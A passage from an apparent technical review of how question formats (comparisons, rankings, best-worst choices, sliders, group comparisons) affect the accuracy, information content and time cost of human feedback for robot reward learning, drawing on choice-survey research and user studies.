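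Training in regret did not transfer to a new game about a spaceship, although training in partial return did. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that calculating regret and learning a second game tired people out. Those trained in regret found it harder to focus and rated themselves as worse at the calculation. But they rated the difficulty of focusing at only 2.4 on average, on a scale from 1 ("very easy") to 7 ("very difficult"), so fatigue may not be the whole explanation. There was also less room for improvement, because the control group already matched regret 73% of the time.

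The researchers then trained reward functions on the answers and checked how often those functions led to near-optimal driving. Most methods helped, including the regret training that had failed to change people's answers in the new game. The regret training result is hard to interpret. The researchers also judged these comparisons from graphs, without significance tests.

People trained in partial return followed the assumed rule more closely, but the reward functions learned from their answers were worse in the original game. This was probably because most pairs showed paths with the same number of moves. Adding ten points to every move would add the same total to both paths, so the answers couldn't show whether moving gained or lost points. A vehicle that learns a positive reward for moving may never finish its delivery. Adding 50 artificial answers about paths of different lengths improved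 the results.

### Steering people or measuring them

One objection is that these methods steer people towards the answers an algorithm is designed for instead of measuring what they want. If a robot can't interpret the resident's preferences, teaching her to express different ones may only hide the problem. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues reply that their methods leave the reward function unchanged and alter only how people use it to produce preferences. The resident would still want the same things but would learn to express them in a way the robot can interpret.

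This reply works for the delivery game because the researchers fixed the rewards in advance, and both "which path earned more points?" and "which driver made better decisions?" have correct answers under the same scoring. They also considered whether their methods had just taught people the scoring better. If so, the same group's answers should have fitted both rules best, but in the display and training experiments on the original game, each group's answers fitted its own target rule best.

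The reply is weaker when people answer from their own preferences. Nobody has assigned the resident points for speed and safety, so we can't check whether a new question changes her reward function. If she constructs her preferences while answering, a question about immediate outcomes may lead her to care less about what happens after the pass. Her answers would then be consistent and fit the robot's model, but the robot might still learn a reward function she wouldn't endorse.

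Participants agreed more with the regret rule than with the partial return rule. On a seven-point scale from "always disagreed" to "always agreed", those trained in regret rated their rule 6.3 on average, while those trained in partial return rated theirs 4.2. Training can therefore make people follow a rule they often disagree with. For this reason, regret is the safer target in this game, even though partial return is easier to calculate and more common in reward learning.

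Asking people two questions could avoid forcing them to judge by a single rule. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues point out that a robot can learn from partial return that winning a lottery is better than losing it, and from regret that buying the ticket was a bad decision. Both are true, and a robot could learn more by collecting both kinds of answer, provided it records which question each person answered.

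## Questions with more options or richer answers

A robot can also try to learn more from each question by showing more items or asking for a fuller answer. Instead of comparing two passes, the resident could watch four and pick the best, or put all four in order. Her answer could contain more information, but she would take longer and have more chances to make a mistake.

### What an answer about four items could tell

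If every answer is equally likely beforehand, an answer carries at most $\log_2 n$ bits, where $n$ is the number of possible answers. Picking the best of four passes gives up to 2 bits. Ranking all four gives up to 4.6 bits, because there are 24 possible rankings. In a best-worst choice, the resident names the best and the worst pass but doesn't order the two in between, so there are 12 possible answers and up to 3.6 bits.

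Four passes also make six pairs. Six comparisons have 64 possible patterns of answers, or 6 bits, but only 24 of those patterns fit an ordering. Someone who makes no mistakes therefore conveys at most 4.6 bits, and a robot that chooses each comparison based on the earlier answers needs at most five comparisons. The redundant answers are still useful if people make mistakes. If the resident chooses A over B, B over C and C over A, the robot can detect the contradiction and ask again. It can't detect a mistake in a ranking this way, because a ranking can't contradict itself.

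Mistakes reduce all these figures. Suppose the robot knows that the four passes are worth 3, 2, 1 and 0 points to the resident, but not which is which, and that she answers with $\beta = 1$. She ranks the passes by picking the best, then the best of those left, and so on (the Plackett–Luce model). The last column shows the expected information gain under these assumptions.

| Answer | Possible answers | Maximum bits | Bits at β = 1 |
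|---|---|---|---|
| One comparison | 2 | 1 | 0.36 |
| Best of four | 4 | 2 | 0.63 |
| Best and worst of four | 12 | 3.6 | 1.10 |
| Ranking of four | 24 | 4.6 | 1.40 |
| All six comparisons | 64 | 4.6 | At most 2.15 |

The best-worst choice gives nearly 80% as much information as the ranking and requires two decisions instead of three. The ranking's figure assumes that the resident takes as much care over third place as over first. If she picks her favourite carefully and puts the rest in random order, the ranking carries 0.63 bits, the same as if she had named only her favourite. A robot that treats the rest of the order as her real preferences will also learn false preferences from it.

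### How choice surveys measure error

Economists have studied this problem for decades with stated-choice surveys, in which people choose between hypothetical options such as train journeys with different prices and travel times. Nobody knows the right answers, so economists estimate people's error from their choices. They assume that each option's value depends on its features (or attributes). They use the same choice model as reward learning, but call it a logit model and write its scale parameter as $\lambda$ instead of $\beta$. The error variance is $\pi^2/(6\lambda^2)$, so halving $\lambda$ from 1 to 0.5 quadruples it. A person choosing between two options whose values differ by one point then picks the better one 62% of the time instead of 73%.

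As with $\beta$, only the product of $\lambda$ and the values matters. To measure the effect of a survey's design, economists give people different versions, assume that each attribute has the same value in every version, and let $\lambda$ depend on features such as the number of options and attributes. If $\lambda$ is lower in one version, people's choices there fit a single set of values less closely.

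This measures consistency, not accuracy, and things other than error can affect it. If five options lead some people to care more about price and others to care less, $\lambda$ may fall even if everybody answers perfectly. In *Essays on Choice Modeling*, a thesis that reviews this literature, Contu (2013) repeats a warning that researchers can't completely separate differences in scale from differences in preferences.

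### Which features raise error most

DeShazo and Fermo (2002), in *Designing Choice Sets for Stated Preference Methods*, ran two studies, one with two to seven options per question and the other with six to nine. According to Contu, they found the least error with three options. Error rose when they increased the number of attributes from seven to nine, and rose considerably when more attributes differed between the options.

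In *Assessing the influence of design dimensions on stated choice experiment estimates*, Caussade, Ortúzar and colleagues (2005) varied five features of a survey about travel times and costs: the number of options, the number of attributes, the number of levels per attribute, the range of those levels, and the number of questions per person. All five affected the error variance. Contu reports that the number of attributes, which went from four to six, had the largest effect, followed by the number of options and then the range of levels. The number of levels had about a third of the effect of the number of attributes, and the number of questions had the smallest effect.

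Adding attributes to each option seems to increase error more than adding options does. In reward learning, a longer clip or chatbot reply resembles an option with more attributes, because there is more to weigh. To reduce errors, designers should probably shorten each option before they reduce the number of options.

Questions can be made too simple, however. *Modeling the Effects of Including/Excluding Attributes in Choice Experiments* reports that including more of the relevant attributes made choices more variable but reduced bias. *Effects of Stated Choice Design Dimensions on Model Estimates* (2010) also mentions the concern that simple designs leave out things that matter to the decision. A resident who sees only the robot's speed, and not how close it comes to her, may answer very consistently and still mislead the robot. Averaging many answers can remove the extra random error from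 a complicated question, but it can't make up for a relevant detail that the question left out.

The extra error seems to be mostly random. Caussade and colleagues found no systematic effect of design on willingness to pay, the amount of money people would give up for an improvement such as a shorter journey. It is the ratio of two estimated values, so $\lambda$ cancels out, and a change that only adds random error shouldn't affect it. Meyerhoff, Oehlmann and Weller (2015), in *The Influence of Design Dimensions on Stated Choices in an Environmental Context*, also found that all their design features affected error variance, and that allowing for this didn't significantly change willingness to pay. But Contu describes a study in which the number of options raised the estimated value of travel time in Australia and Taiwan and lowered it in Chile.

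Researchers also disagree about whether more options mean more error. Several surveys in Contu's review found, like DeShazo and Fermo, that error first falls and then rises as options are added. One of these, *How many choice sets and alternatives are optimal?* (Chung, Boyer and Han, 2011), used between three and twelve options. In another survey, people could decide how many options to see, and those who chose four or six were generally more consistent. Their consistency may have more to do with who likes choosing than with the effect of the number of options.

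Conlon, Dellaert and van Soest (2001), in *Complexity and Accuracy in Consumer Choice*, found no significant effect at all from the combined number of options (three, four, five or seven) and attributes (three or seven). They used a different measure, which corrects for guessing. If a person picks the best of $J$ options with probability $p$, her accuracy is

$$\frac{p - 1/J}{1 - 1/J}$$

which is 0 for someone who guesses and 1 for someone who never errs. The resident in the earlier example picks the best of four speeds 64% of the time, and the better of the two closest speeds 73% of the time. Her corrected accuracy is 0.53 for the four and 0.46 for the pair, so the harder-looking question comes out ahead. "Accuracy" here still means agreement with preferences that Conlon and colleagues estimated from people's choices, not with a known truth.

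### Fatigue

People who answer many questions seem to get better at first and worse later. Contu reports that choices in the study by Caussade and colleagues became more consistent until about the tenth question, and that an earlier study with up to 120 questions also found learning followed by fatigue. But the pattern isn't reliable. An analysis of five datasets from different countries found no clear trend, and the studies that do find fatigue mostly find small effects. People also answer faster as they go on, perhaps because they have learned the task or want to finish.

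Some tired people quit the survey instead of answering badly. Meyerhoff and colleagues found that people were more likely to abandon the survey if it had more questions, more attributes or five options. A dataset of completed surveys can make long or complicated questions look less harmful than they are, because the people who coped worst are missing. *Developing the Questionnaire*, a guide to these surveys, recommends randomising the order of the questions, which at least keeps practice and fatigue from affecting some questions more than others.

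### Evenly matched options

Marketing researchers use the term utility balance for offering people options they like about equally. *The Importance of Utility Balance in Efficient Choice Designs* (Huber and Zwerina, 1996) shows that designers with rough prior estimates of people's preferences can make surveys statistically more efficient by choosing options closer in value. This agrees with the earlier calculation that close comparisons are the most informative for estimating the size of a difference. Both results assume that $\lambda$ stays the same however close the options are.

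This assumption is doubtful because two options of equal value are usually each better in some respects and worse in others. A slow pass that brushes the resident's sleeve and a fast pass at two metres may have the same total reward, but she has to weigh speed against distance to see that. Conlon and colleagues found that choices were less accurate when the options were closer in total value and when their attributes varied more or favoured different options. Part of the first effect follows from the choice model, in which people always do worse on closer options, so the effect of the attributes is better evidence that trade-offs themselves are difficult.

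Hauser and Toubia (2005), in *The Impact of Utility Balance and Endogeneity in Conjoint Analysis*, examined software that uses a person's earlier answers to choose each new question, showing pairs as close as possible in estimated value. They concluded that this method distorts the results by making the less important attributes look more important relative to the others. In one empirical example, errors on these balanced questions were at least as large as on questions fixed in advance, which removes a supposed advantage of balance but doesn't show that balance always causes more mistakes.

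The distortion is more worrying than the errors because more questions of the same kind may not remove it. A robot that picks questions adaptively could have a similar problem, since every mistake the resident makes also affects what the robot asks next.

### Partial and full rankings

Best-worst choices don't require people to rank the middle items, which are often the hardest to tell apart. In *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales*, Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2017) had crowdworkers judge how positive or negative words and phrases were. Best-worst choices among four terms gave significantly more reliable scores than a rating scale with the same total number of annotations. They measured reliability by split-half correlation, so this result is again about consistency.

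Equal numbers of annotations also don't mean equal effort. A best-worst annotation covers four terms and a rating covers one, so the best-worst annotators looked at each term about four times as often. The result still matters to anyone who pays per annotation, but it doesn't show that people judge terms better in the best-worst format.

In *SP-Rank*, Hosseini, Mandal and Puhan (2026) used questions with known answers. They asked 1,152 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk to order countries by population, films by box-office earnings and paintings by auction price. Each question showed four or five items, spaced six places apart in the true order. Some people gave a full ranking, and others picked only the top one, two or three items. In most versions, participants also predicted how other people would answer.

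The individual accuracy scores in *SP-Rank* can't show which format people answer most accurately, because each format has its own scale. With five items, random guessing scores 20% on average for picking the top item, 40% for the top two and 60% for the top three. Full rankings are scored by Kendall's tau, which averages 0 for random guessing and is 1 for a perfect order.

It is fairer to compare the orders produced by pooling everyone's answers, since Hosseini and colleagues score these by Kendall's tau for every format. With four items and a standard points system for pooling, top choices scored 0.17 to 0.20 and full rankings scored 0.14. With five items, top choices scored 0.05 to 0.10 and full rankings 0.07 to 0.10. Full rankings show no clear advantage, even though the score covers the whole order and a top choice gives no direct information about the lower places.

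The lower ranks may still have been useful. A tau of 0.14 means that only 57% of pairs are in the right order, which is strangely poor for questions such as whether the United States has more people than Kenya. When scores are this close to chance, differences between formats are hard to see.

Hosseini and colleagues also pooled the answers with a method that favours answers that were more common than people predicted, on the theory that experts know what the majority gets wrong. The table shows the resulting tau.

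| Own answer | Four items, predicts top choice | Four items, predicts ranking | Five items, predicts top choice | Five items, predicts ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top choice | 0.32 | 0.61 | 0.24 | 0.57 |
| Full ranking | 0.31 | 0.65 | 0.40 | 0.83 |

With four items, asking people for a fuller answer about their own opinion made almost no difference to the score, while asking for a fuller prediction doubled it. With five items, both helped. But people who picked three of the five items and predicted a ranking did as well as those who ranked all five (0.86 against 0.83), so ranking one's own favourites seems to have helped little. Judging by the number of people and questions, each five-item question had only about 16 answers in each format, too few for small differences to be meaningful.

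### Information per second

The best data on the cost of richer answers come from Martín-Urcelay, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Labels*. They wanted software to learn which words are positive and which are negative. People can label one word at a time, pick the most positive word from a list and label it, or rank the whole list and mark where the positive words end. The researchers timed people on the last two tasks with lists of two to eight words. Straight lines described the average times well:

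$$t_{\text{pick}} = 4.01 + 0.63\,n, \qquad t_{\text{rank}} = -0.32 + 4.41\,n$$

where $n$ is the number of words and $t$ is in seconds. An extra word adds about 0.6 seconds to picking and 4.4 seconds to ranking.

They then used simulated people to measure how many questions the software needed to classify words with 75% accuracy. Multiplying that number by the response times gives the total time a person would have spent.

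| Question | Maximum bits | Seconds per answer | Questions needed | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label one word | 1 | 4.4 | 1,310 | 95 minutes |
| Pick and label one of four | 3 | 6.5 | 468 | 51 minutes |
| Rank and label four | 6.9 | 17.3 | 191 | 55 minutes |

The paper reports about 4.3 bits for the ranking, but its own formula gives 6.9. Ranking cuts the number of questions by 85% but the time by only 42%. Picking one word takes more than twice as many questions as ranking, but slightly less time overall.

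Martín-Urcelay and colleagues also estimated the information per second for each list length. It peaks at three words for picking, but for ranking it keeps rising up to ten words, the longest list they considered. They report that choosing questions this way cuts learning time by more than 57% compared with labels. However, nobody timed a ranking of ten words. The straight line predicts that it would take 44 seconds, while a curve that fitted only slightly worse predicts 52. With that curve, the maximum bits per second for ranking would peak at seven or eight words.

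The simulated people are a bigger problem. The simulation draws a score for each word from the range of scores that real people gave, then orders the words by those scores. It leaves out fatigue and any loss of care further down the ranking, which may affect real people. Contu describes a 1994 study by Bradley and Daly in which choices became noisier further down the ranking.

The checks for inattention also suggest that real people find ranking harder. Each format included five questions with obvious answers, such as "happy" and "sad", and the researchers dropped anyone who got one wrong. Of 101 participants, 83 passed the checks for picking and only 63 passed those for ranking. If everyone was equally likely to make a mistake, the error rates were about 4% and 9% per question, even though each question showed only two words. The gap is partly because a ranking has more parts to get wrong,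 and some people may have struggled with the bar that separates positive from negative words. The ranking times come only from people who passed the checks, who were unusually careful.

### When more options pay

Whether a fuller answer is worth the time depends largely on how long people spend looking at the items. People can read four words in a moment, but four ten-second clips take 40 seconds to watch. The table combines the information at $\beta = 1$ from the start of this section with the measured response times, adding ten seconds of viewing per clip. The figures are rough because the times include labelling.

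| Question | Bits per minute, words | Bits per minute, clips |
|---|---|---|
| Compare two | 4.1 | 0.85 |
| Pick the best of four | 5.8 | 0.82 |
| Rank four | 4.8 | 1.46 |
| Rank four, with only first place careful | 2.2 | 0.66 |

With words, picking the best of four is the most efficient, because the extra options take almost no time to read but ordering them takes a long time. With clips, ranking is more efficient, because a person who has spent 40 seconds watching needs only another ten to put them in order. An interface that plays several clips at once would reduce this advantage. Carelessness would too, and if only first place is reliable, ranking becomes the worst choice in both columns.

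A designer can check for this by asking some people to compare the items they ranked third and fourth. If those comparisons agree with the ranking little more than half the time, the robot should ignore the lower places, and the designer should stop asking for them. If agreement falls gradually down the list, the robot can use a lower $\beta$ for each successive place and still learn from the lower ones.

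## User studies with learning robots and reinforcement-learning agents

In a user study, people answer questions about the behaviour of a real or simulated agent, and researchers can observe the answers, the people giving them and what the agent learns. In a study by Bıyık and colleagues, participants found the information-gain questions easier, but nobody could check whether they answered them more accurately. Most other user studies record how hard the questions felt, how long people took or how well the trained agent performed, but seldom whether the answers were right.

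### Which formats people find easy

*Interaction Considerations in Learning from Humans* (Koppol, Admoni and Simmons, 2021) compared four response formats in one experiment with 144 online workers. Half judged a simulated lunar lander that had to touch down upright between two flags, and half judged one-word captions for photographs. Each worker answered five questions in every format, and the researchers balanced the order of the formats.

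| Format | Lander | Captions |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrating | Fly the lander with the keyboard | Type a caption |
| Labelling | Give one flight a thumbs-up or thumbs-down | Give one caption a thumbs-up or thumbs-down |
| Comparing | Pick the better of two flights | Pick the better of two captions |
| Marking | Select the best part of one flight | Select the parts of the photo that best justify the caption |

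The researchers measured mental load in two ways. After finishing each format, people rated how much effort it took. While answering, they also had to press a key whenever a small circle turned pink, on the theory that people react more slowly when the main task takes up more of their attention.

People rated marking as the hardest format in both tasks, and it was also the slowest and most frustrating. But in the caption task, they reacted to the circle faster while marking than in any other format. In the lander task, the only significant difference in reaction time was between demonstrating and labelling. People reacted more slowly while demonstrating, although they didn't rate it as significantly harder. Koppol and colleagues suggest that slow questions may give people more opportunities to respond to the circle. A designer looking for the least demanding format would choose differently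 depending on which measure she used.

Labelling often did better than comparing, although comparisons are commonly assumed to be easier. People were more confident in their labels than in their comparisons in both tasks, and in the lander task they also gave them faster. Comparisons may have taken longer there simply because people had to watch two flights instead of one, since speed didn't differ significantly in the caption task, where the extra item was a single word. People may have been less confident in their comparisons because it's hard to say which of two crashes was better, even when both obviously deserve a thumbs-down.

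By the signal detection benchmark, people should be right more often when choosing between a good item and a bad one than when judging one item alone, even if they feel less sure. People also didn't always prefer the format they found easier. With the lander, they ranked comparing above labelling as a format they would choose to use, although they rated comparing as more effort. They ranked demonstrating highest, perhaps because they enjoyed flying the lander more than evaluating it.

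Demonstrating is less pleasant with a heavy robot arm. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) compared workload scores from 12 people who answered comparisons about a simulated arm with scores from 12 others who had physically guided an arm in an earlier study. Physical demand was much lower for comparisons (3.8 against 31.7). Overall workload was 17.4 for comparisons and 24.2 for demonstrations, but the difference wasn't significant. Without physical demand, the scores were 20.1 and 22.7, so there is little sign that comparisons also reduced mental effort. The comparisons also came with explanations, which reduced workload by themselves.

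Answering many comparisons can be a heavy burden. Shankar, Ding and Gao (2026), in *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning*, asked ten adults with paralysis how an assistive robot should behave in a kitchen. Participants watched videos and gave their preferences in three ways. They took an average of 4 minutes 10 seconds to fill in a questionnaire about speed, distance and notifications, and 6 minutes 16 seconds to comment in their own words. The third method required 153 comparisons, but the researchers stopped it after 30 minutes, when participants had completed about 41.

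That is about 44 seconds per comparison, so comparing all 153 pairs among the 18 options would have taken nearly two hours. But the researchers had chosen an exhaustive method, which can detect circular preferences because it covers every pair. A knockout tournament can find the favourite in 17 comparisons, or about 12 minutes at the same pace. Participants reported a much higher workload for comparisons than for free comments, but they also spent five times as long on them. The study gives good reason not to ask people with severe impairments to compare every pair, but it doesn't show that one comparison is harder than one rating.

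The study also can't show which method captured people's preferences best. Participants and occupational therapists approved of the rules that a language model derived from the free comments, but Shankar and colleagues couldn't check these rules against the other methods' results, partly because no participant finished the comparisons.

Ratings also seem fairly undemanding. In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026) introduced a learning method called R4 and had eight people rate videos of two simulated robots, an arm reaching for a target and a one-legged hopper. Participants could use as many rating levels as they liked and skip any clip they felt unsure about. The number of levels they chose ranged from 4 to 12, and they reported an average workload of 2.05 on a scale from 1 to 7. That average can include at most five of the eight participants,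 because the researchers added the questionnaire after the first three had finished.

Nobody in this study made comparisons, so the low score doesn't mean that ratings are easier than comparisons. Kharyal and colleagues do cite a study by White and colleagues (2024) in which people found ratings less effortful. This fits the results for labelling. In their own simulated tests, Kharyal and colleagues allowed the same number of answers in each format, and they point out that a person giving comparisons would then have to assess twice as many clips.

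### Expressing the strength of a preference

The robot may not learn the most from the format people find easiest. *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback* (Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues, 2021) showed people two videos of a robot serving a drink. In one format, people could choose either video or answer "about equal". In the other, they moved a slider towards the video they preferred, and further if their preference was stronger. This is one of the cleaner comparisons of formats because both showed the same number of videos and allowed the same number of answers.

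In the first experiment, 18 people gave ten answers in each format to randomly chosen pairs, plus ten slider answers to pairs chosen by information gain. In the second, 14 people used both formats with pairs chosen by information gain. The researchers checked how well the learned reward functions predicted each person's answers to ten more questions.

Reward functions learned from the slider predicted these answers significantly better in both experiments. Yet people rated the three-way choice as slightly but significantly easier, and didn't find the slider significantly more expressive. Their ratings of the robot's learned behaviour also didn't differ significantly between formats. The choice did slightly better with random pairs, and the slider with information gain.

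The slider's advantage may be smaller than it looks, for two reasons. First, the further questions in the main analysis also used the slider. A robot trained on someone's slider answers can learn how far she tends to push the slider, which helps it predict new slider answers even if it has learned no more about what she wants. Second, the slider answers were noisy. With 21 positions, a slider answer could carry up to 4.4 bits, compared with 1.6 bits for a three-way choice. Based on pilot trials, however, Wilde and colleagues assumed random noise with a standard deviation of 0.35 on a slider running from −1 to 1. If every true position were equally likely, a slider answer with this much noise would carry about 0.9 bits and a three-way choice with the same noise about 0.7, a much smaller advantage than the number of positions suggests.

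A more accurate reward function may not change what the robot does. The robot could choose from only 120 ways to serve the drink, so a roughly correct reward function may be enough to pick the best one. In a simulated driving task, too, with questions chosen by information gain, the slider raised the similarity between the learned and true reward weights from 0.77 to 0.86 (1 is a perfect match). But the behaviour learned from choices already earned 97% of the best possible reward, which left little room for improvement.

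*Comparing Comparisons* (2024) proposes learning the strength of preferences without a slider. The person sees two pairs of behaviours, says which pair is easier to compare, and then picks the better behaviour in that pair. If the person finds it easier to choose between passes at 0.6 and 1.2 metres per second than between passes at 0.3 and 0.9, the robot infers that the first two differ more in value, which it couldn't learn from an ordinary comparison. The person also skips the harder comparison, which should reduce errors.

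The method assumes that the ease of a comparison reflects only the difference in value. This is doubtful, because the choice surveys suggest that trade-offs between features also make options hard to compare. The resident also has to look at four behaviours to give an answer that carries at most two bits, the same maximum as picking the best of four. *Comparing Comparisons* reports promising results on standard benchmarks, but presents the reduction in mental effort only as an expectation.

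### Comparing groups of behaviours

People can also save time by judging many behaviours at once. Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, built an interface that arranges an agent's behaviours in a circular chart, with similar ones close together. The user selects two groups, watches their videos and says which group is better. The software converts this judgement into as many pairwise labels as there are behaviours in the larger group, so preferring a group of five to a group of three produces five labels.

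Ten people who use reinforcement learning in their work trained a simulated hopper with this interface and with ordinary pairwise comparisons. They spent 21 minutes giving feedback with each, and the researchers alternated which came first. Participants had instructions to prefer hoppers that moved further to the right and to use height as a tie-breaker, which let the researchers check the answers against the hopper's true reward function.

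| | Pairwise | Groupwise |
|---|---|---|
| Labels produced | Baseline | 87% more |
| Wrong labels | 12.8% | 10.8% |
| Average reward of the trained agent | 648 | 1,043 |

The agent trained with groups did better in seven of the ten sessions, but if the two methods were equally good, it would do at least that well about 17% of the time by chance. Kompatscher and colleagues say they can't claim statistical significance. Participants found the groupwise interface more efficient and useful, but rated the pairwise one as easier to use. The most successful participant found groups more mentally demanding.

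The error rates are valuable because few studies with learning agents report any. By the earlier formula, a label with a 10.8% error rate carries 0.51 bits and one with a 12.8% error rate carries 0.45. With 87% more labels, the groupwise interface would provide about twice as much information in the same time. But this assumes that errors are independent, and labels from the same judgement are not, since most of them may be wrong if someone prefers the wrong group.

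The slightly lower error rate doesn't establish that people judge groups more accurately, either. The groupwise interface let them choose what to compare, which they did about a third of the time, so they may have picked easier questions. But some wrong labels came from how the software paired behaviours, not from people's judgments, because a group can be better overall and still contain a behaviour that is worse than the one it is paired with.

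A simulation in the same paper gave each method the same number of labels to test how useful the labels were. Agents trained on groups suggested by the software performed significantly worse than agents trained on ordinary pairs. Agents trained on groups chosen by a simulated user performed better than those trained on pairs, but not significantly. The benefit of groups therefore seems to come from getting more labels, or from a user who finds useful comparisons. The simulated user had an unrealistic advantage, because it chose groups using the true reward of every behaviour.

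In *Rethinking Opinion Measurement Interfaces for Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (written in 2022 but posted in 2026), Ou, Mayer and colleagues assigned 360 people to six interfaces for improving text summaries and the colours of images. People rated one item, rated several, chose between two, or ranked several. The ranking interface had three versions: one that forbade ties, one that allowed them, and one that also let people show how far apart the items were. Ou and colleagues recommend the last version because its answers combine the strengths of ratings and rankings. This agrees with the case for the slider, which also records both the strength and the direction of a preference.

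### Errors when neither behaviour is clearly better

The most direct evidence on accuracy comes from a small experiment in *DAPPER* (Kadokawa, Frey and colleagues, 2025), a paper on teaching a four-legged robot to walk. Five people answered the same 105 questions. Each question showed a reference video of the desired walk alongside two other walks, and participants picked the one closer to the reference or answered "can't decide". The walks differed in how high the robot held its body and how far it tilted.

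The researchers measured how far each walk was from the target as

$$d = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\left(\frac{|\text{height} - 45\text{ cm}|}{40\text{ cm}} + \frac{|\text{tilt}|}{20^\circ}\right)$$

and how easy a question should be by the difference between the two values of $d$. This difference, which they call discriminability, can be zero even if the walks look nothing alike. A level robot at 37 centimetres is crouching and one at 53 is standing tall, but both are 8 centimetres from the target, so neither is the right answer.

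When discriminability was low, people couldn't decide on about 60% of questions. They decided more often as it increased, and always did above 0.4. When they chose, they were right more than 80% of the time at every level of difficulty, and above 0.3 they were always right. A level robot at the target height and one 16 centimetres too high have a discriminability of 0.28, just below 0.3.

The 80% figure makes hard questions look easier than they are because it leaves out the ones people declined to answer. Suppose people decide on 40% of the hardest questions and are right 80% of the time when they do, but would guess at random on the other 60% if they had to choose. Forcing them to choose would lower their overall accuracy to 62%. Each forced answer would then provide about 0.04 bits of information, while a question with a "can't decide" option would provide about 0.11 on average, because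 the robot wouldn't mistake guesses for real preferences.

Some of the remaining errors may reflect participants' preferences rather than misjudgments. Participants could give height and tilt whatever importance they liked, but the formula treats 8 centimetres of height as equivalent to 4 degrees of tilt. Someone who cares more about tilt will sometimes give answers that differ from the formula's on close questions, even if she sees both walks perfectly. Since everyone answered in the same format, the experiment can't show whether ratings would have produced more or fewer errors.

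Kadokawa and colleagues used these results to design the simulated annotators in the rest of their experiments. These annotators answer only when discriminability exceeds a threshold of 0.2, 0.3 or 0.4, and their answers are always correct. Assuming perfect accuracy is reasonable for the two higher thresholds but probably too generous at 0.2, since the real participants were not always right below 0.3.

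### Explaining what the robot is unsure about

A robot can make a comparison easier to answer by telling the person what to look for. In the main experiment by Merker and colleagues, 12 people compared ways for a robot arm to carry a cup of coffee. The researchers gave them four goals: keep the cup upright, stay close to the table, and keep away from both the laptop and the person. Earlier demonstrations had taught the robot about all but one of these goals. In half the conditions, the robot named the remaining goal and asked people to focus on it.

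The experiment also varied the robot's starting assumptions. In the standard condition, the robot kept everything it had inferred from the demonstrations. In the other, it discarded what it had inferred about the poorly taught goal and treated irrelevant objects as unimportant. Participants tried all four combinations of explanation and starting assumptions, with ten questions for each of two tasks.

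Both changes significantly improved the robot's learned reward function, measured against the one behind the assigned goals, and each helped more when combined with the other. Explanations also made the questions easier to answer and reduced workload. The better starting assumptions had no effect on workload and didn't make the questions feel any easier.

An explanation adds information, so the two questions being compared asked for different things. Suppose the resident must choose between a slow pass that almost touches her and a faster pass at a distance of two metres. If the robot asks which is better, she has to weigh speed against distance. If it asks her to focus on distance, the answer is obvious, but it no longer reveals how she weighs the two. The explanation changes what counts as a correct answer, as the wording and training interventions did in the delivery game.

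The explanation also changes how the robot interprets the answer. After giving an explanation, the robot assumed people paid attention only to the named goal, and it ignored everything else when updating its reward function. The improvement may therefore come from more accurate answers, a better interpretation of them, or both. Merker and colleagues don't report answer error rates, which would help separate these effects. They also gave the robot perfect knowledge of which goal needed attention, whereas a real robot would have to work that out and would sometimes be wrong.

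The benefit may not last beyond the first few questions. In simulations with one poorly taught goal, robots that used explanations did best after a few questions and then got worse. Their questions taught them about the named goal but not how to balance it against the others. Similarly, one participant wasn't sure how much to prioritise the named goal, and another preferred to balance the goals herself. Overall, participants didn't significantly prefer the conditions with explanations.

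### Judging answers by the agent they produce

A trained agent's performance is a poor measure of how accurately people answered, although it is what designers ultimately care about. Kharyal and colleagues trained agents on the same human ratings with two different algorithms. On the hopper, their own algorithm reached an average reward of 1,410, while an older one reached 724. Because the ratings were the same, the whole difference came from the algorithms. It is proportionally larger than the difference between the groupwise and pairwise interfaces.

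Chance also has a large effect on training. In simulations by Kompatscher and colleagues, the rewards of five agents trained on the hopper with pairwise comparisons had a standard deviation of 471, more than the difference of 395 between the two interfaces in their user study.

A change of format can also require a change of algorithm. Ou and colleagues list nine optimisers, programs that use people's answers to decide what to show them next. One takes ratings as direct measures of value, while the others are designed for choices, rankings or relative ratings. If a system that uses rankings produces better images than one that uses ratings, the difference may come from the optimiser rather than the format. None of the nine can use "I don't know", an answer that all six interfaces allowed.

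The table lists what each user study held equal and what it measured.

| Study | Held equal | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Koppol and colleagues | Number of questions | Load, time, confidence and preferred format |
| Wilde and colleagues | Number of questions and of videos | Prediction of later answers, ease, satisfaction with the learned behaviour |
| Kompatscher and colleagues | Time | Accuracy, ease, final policy |
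| Kadokawa and colleagues | One format, same questions for everyone | Accuracy, time |
| Merker and colleagues | Number of questions | Accuracy of the learned reward function, ease |
| Shankar and colleagues | Neither time nor number of questions | Time, workload |
| Kharyal and colleagues | One format, 100 ratings per task | Workload, final policy |
| Ou and colleagues | The two tasks | People's feedback during optimisation |

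No study held the information in an answer equal across all its formats. The experiment by Koppol and colleagues came closest, because its labelling and comparison formats both had two possible answers. The researchers could also have measured accuracy, since they recorded people's answers and made sure that half of the lander flights they showed were failures. A thumbs-up for a crash is clearly an error, and so is choosing a crash over a safe landing. They could also have scored demonstrations by counting how many participants landed upright between the flags.

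## Choosing a question format for reward learning

Error rates depend on the items, the interface and the people, so a designer can't look up the most accurate format for a new robot but can measure accuracy in a pilot. The designer tries each format on questions with known answers, estimates its error rate and time per answer, and calculates how much information it provides per minute. Before choosing a format or a mixture, the designer also checks whether the formats shift people's real preferences in different directions.

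### A pilot with known answers

In a pilot, people can answer factual questions, such as which of two passes was faster, or answer according to an assigned reward function. The questions should be about as hard as the real ones, because every format looks accurate on obvious choices. The designer then fits a separate $\beta$ to the answers in each format.

Suppose, in an invented example, that a pilot tests pairwise comparisons against picking the best of four. If all $K$ answers are equally likely beforehand and errors (at rate $e$) fall evenly on the wrong options, an answer carries

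$$\log_2 K - H(e) - e\log_2(K-1)$$

bits. For two options, this is the same as the earlier formula, $1 - H(e)$.

| | Comparison | Best of four |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 10% | 25% |
| $\beta$, if the best option is worth one point more than each other option | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| Bits per answer | 0.53 | 0.79 |
| Seconds per answer | 8 | 16 |
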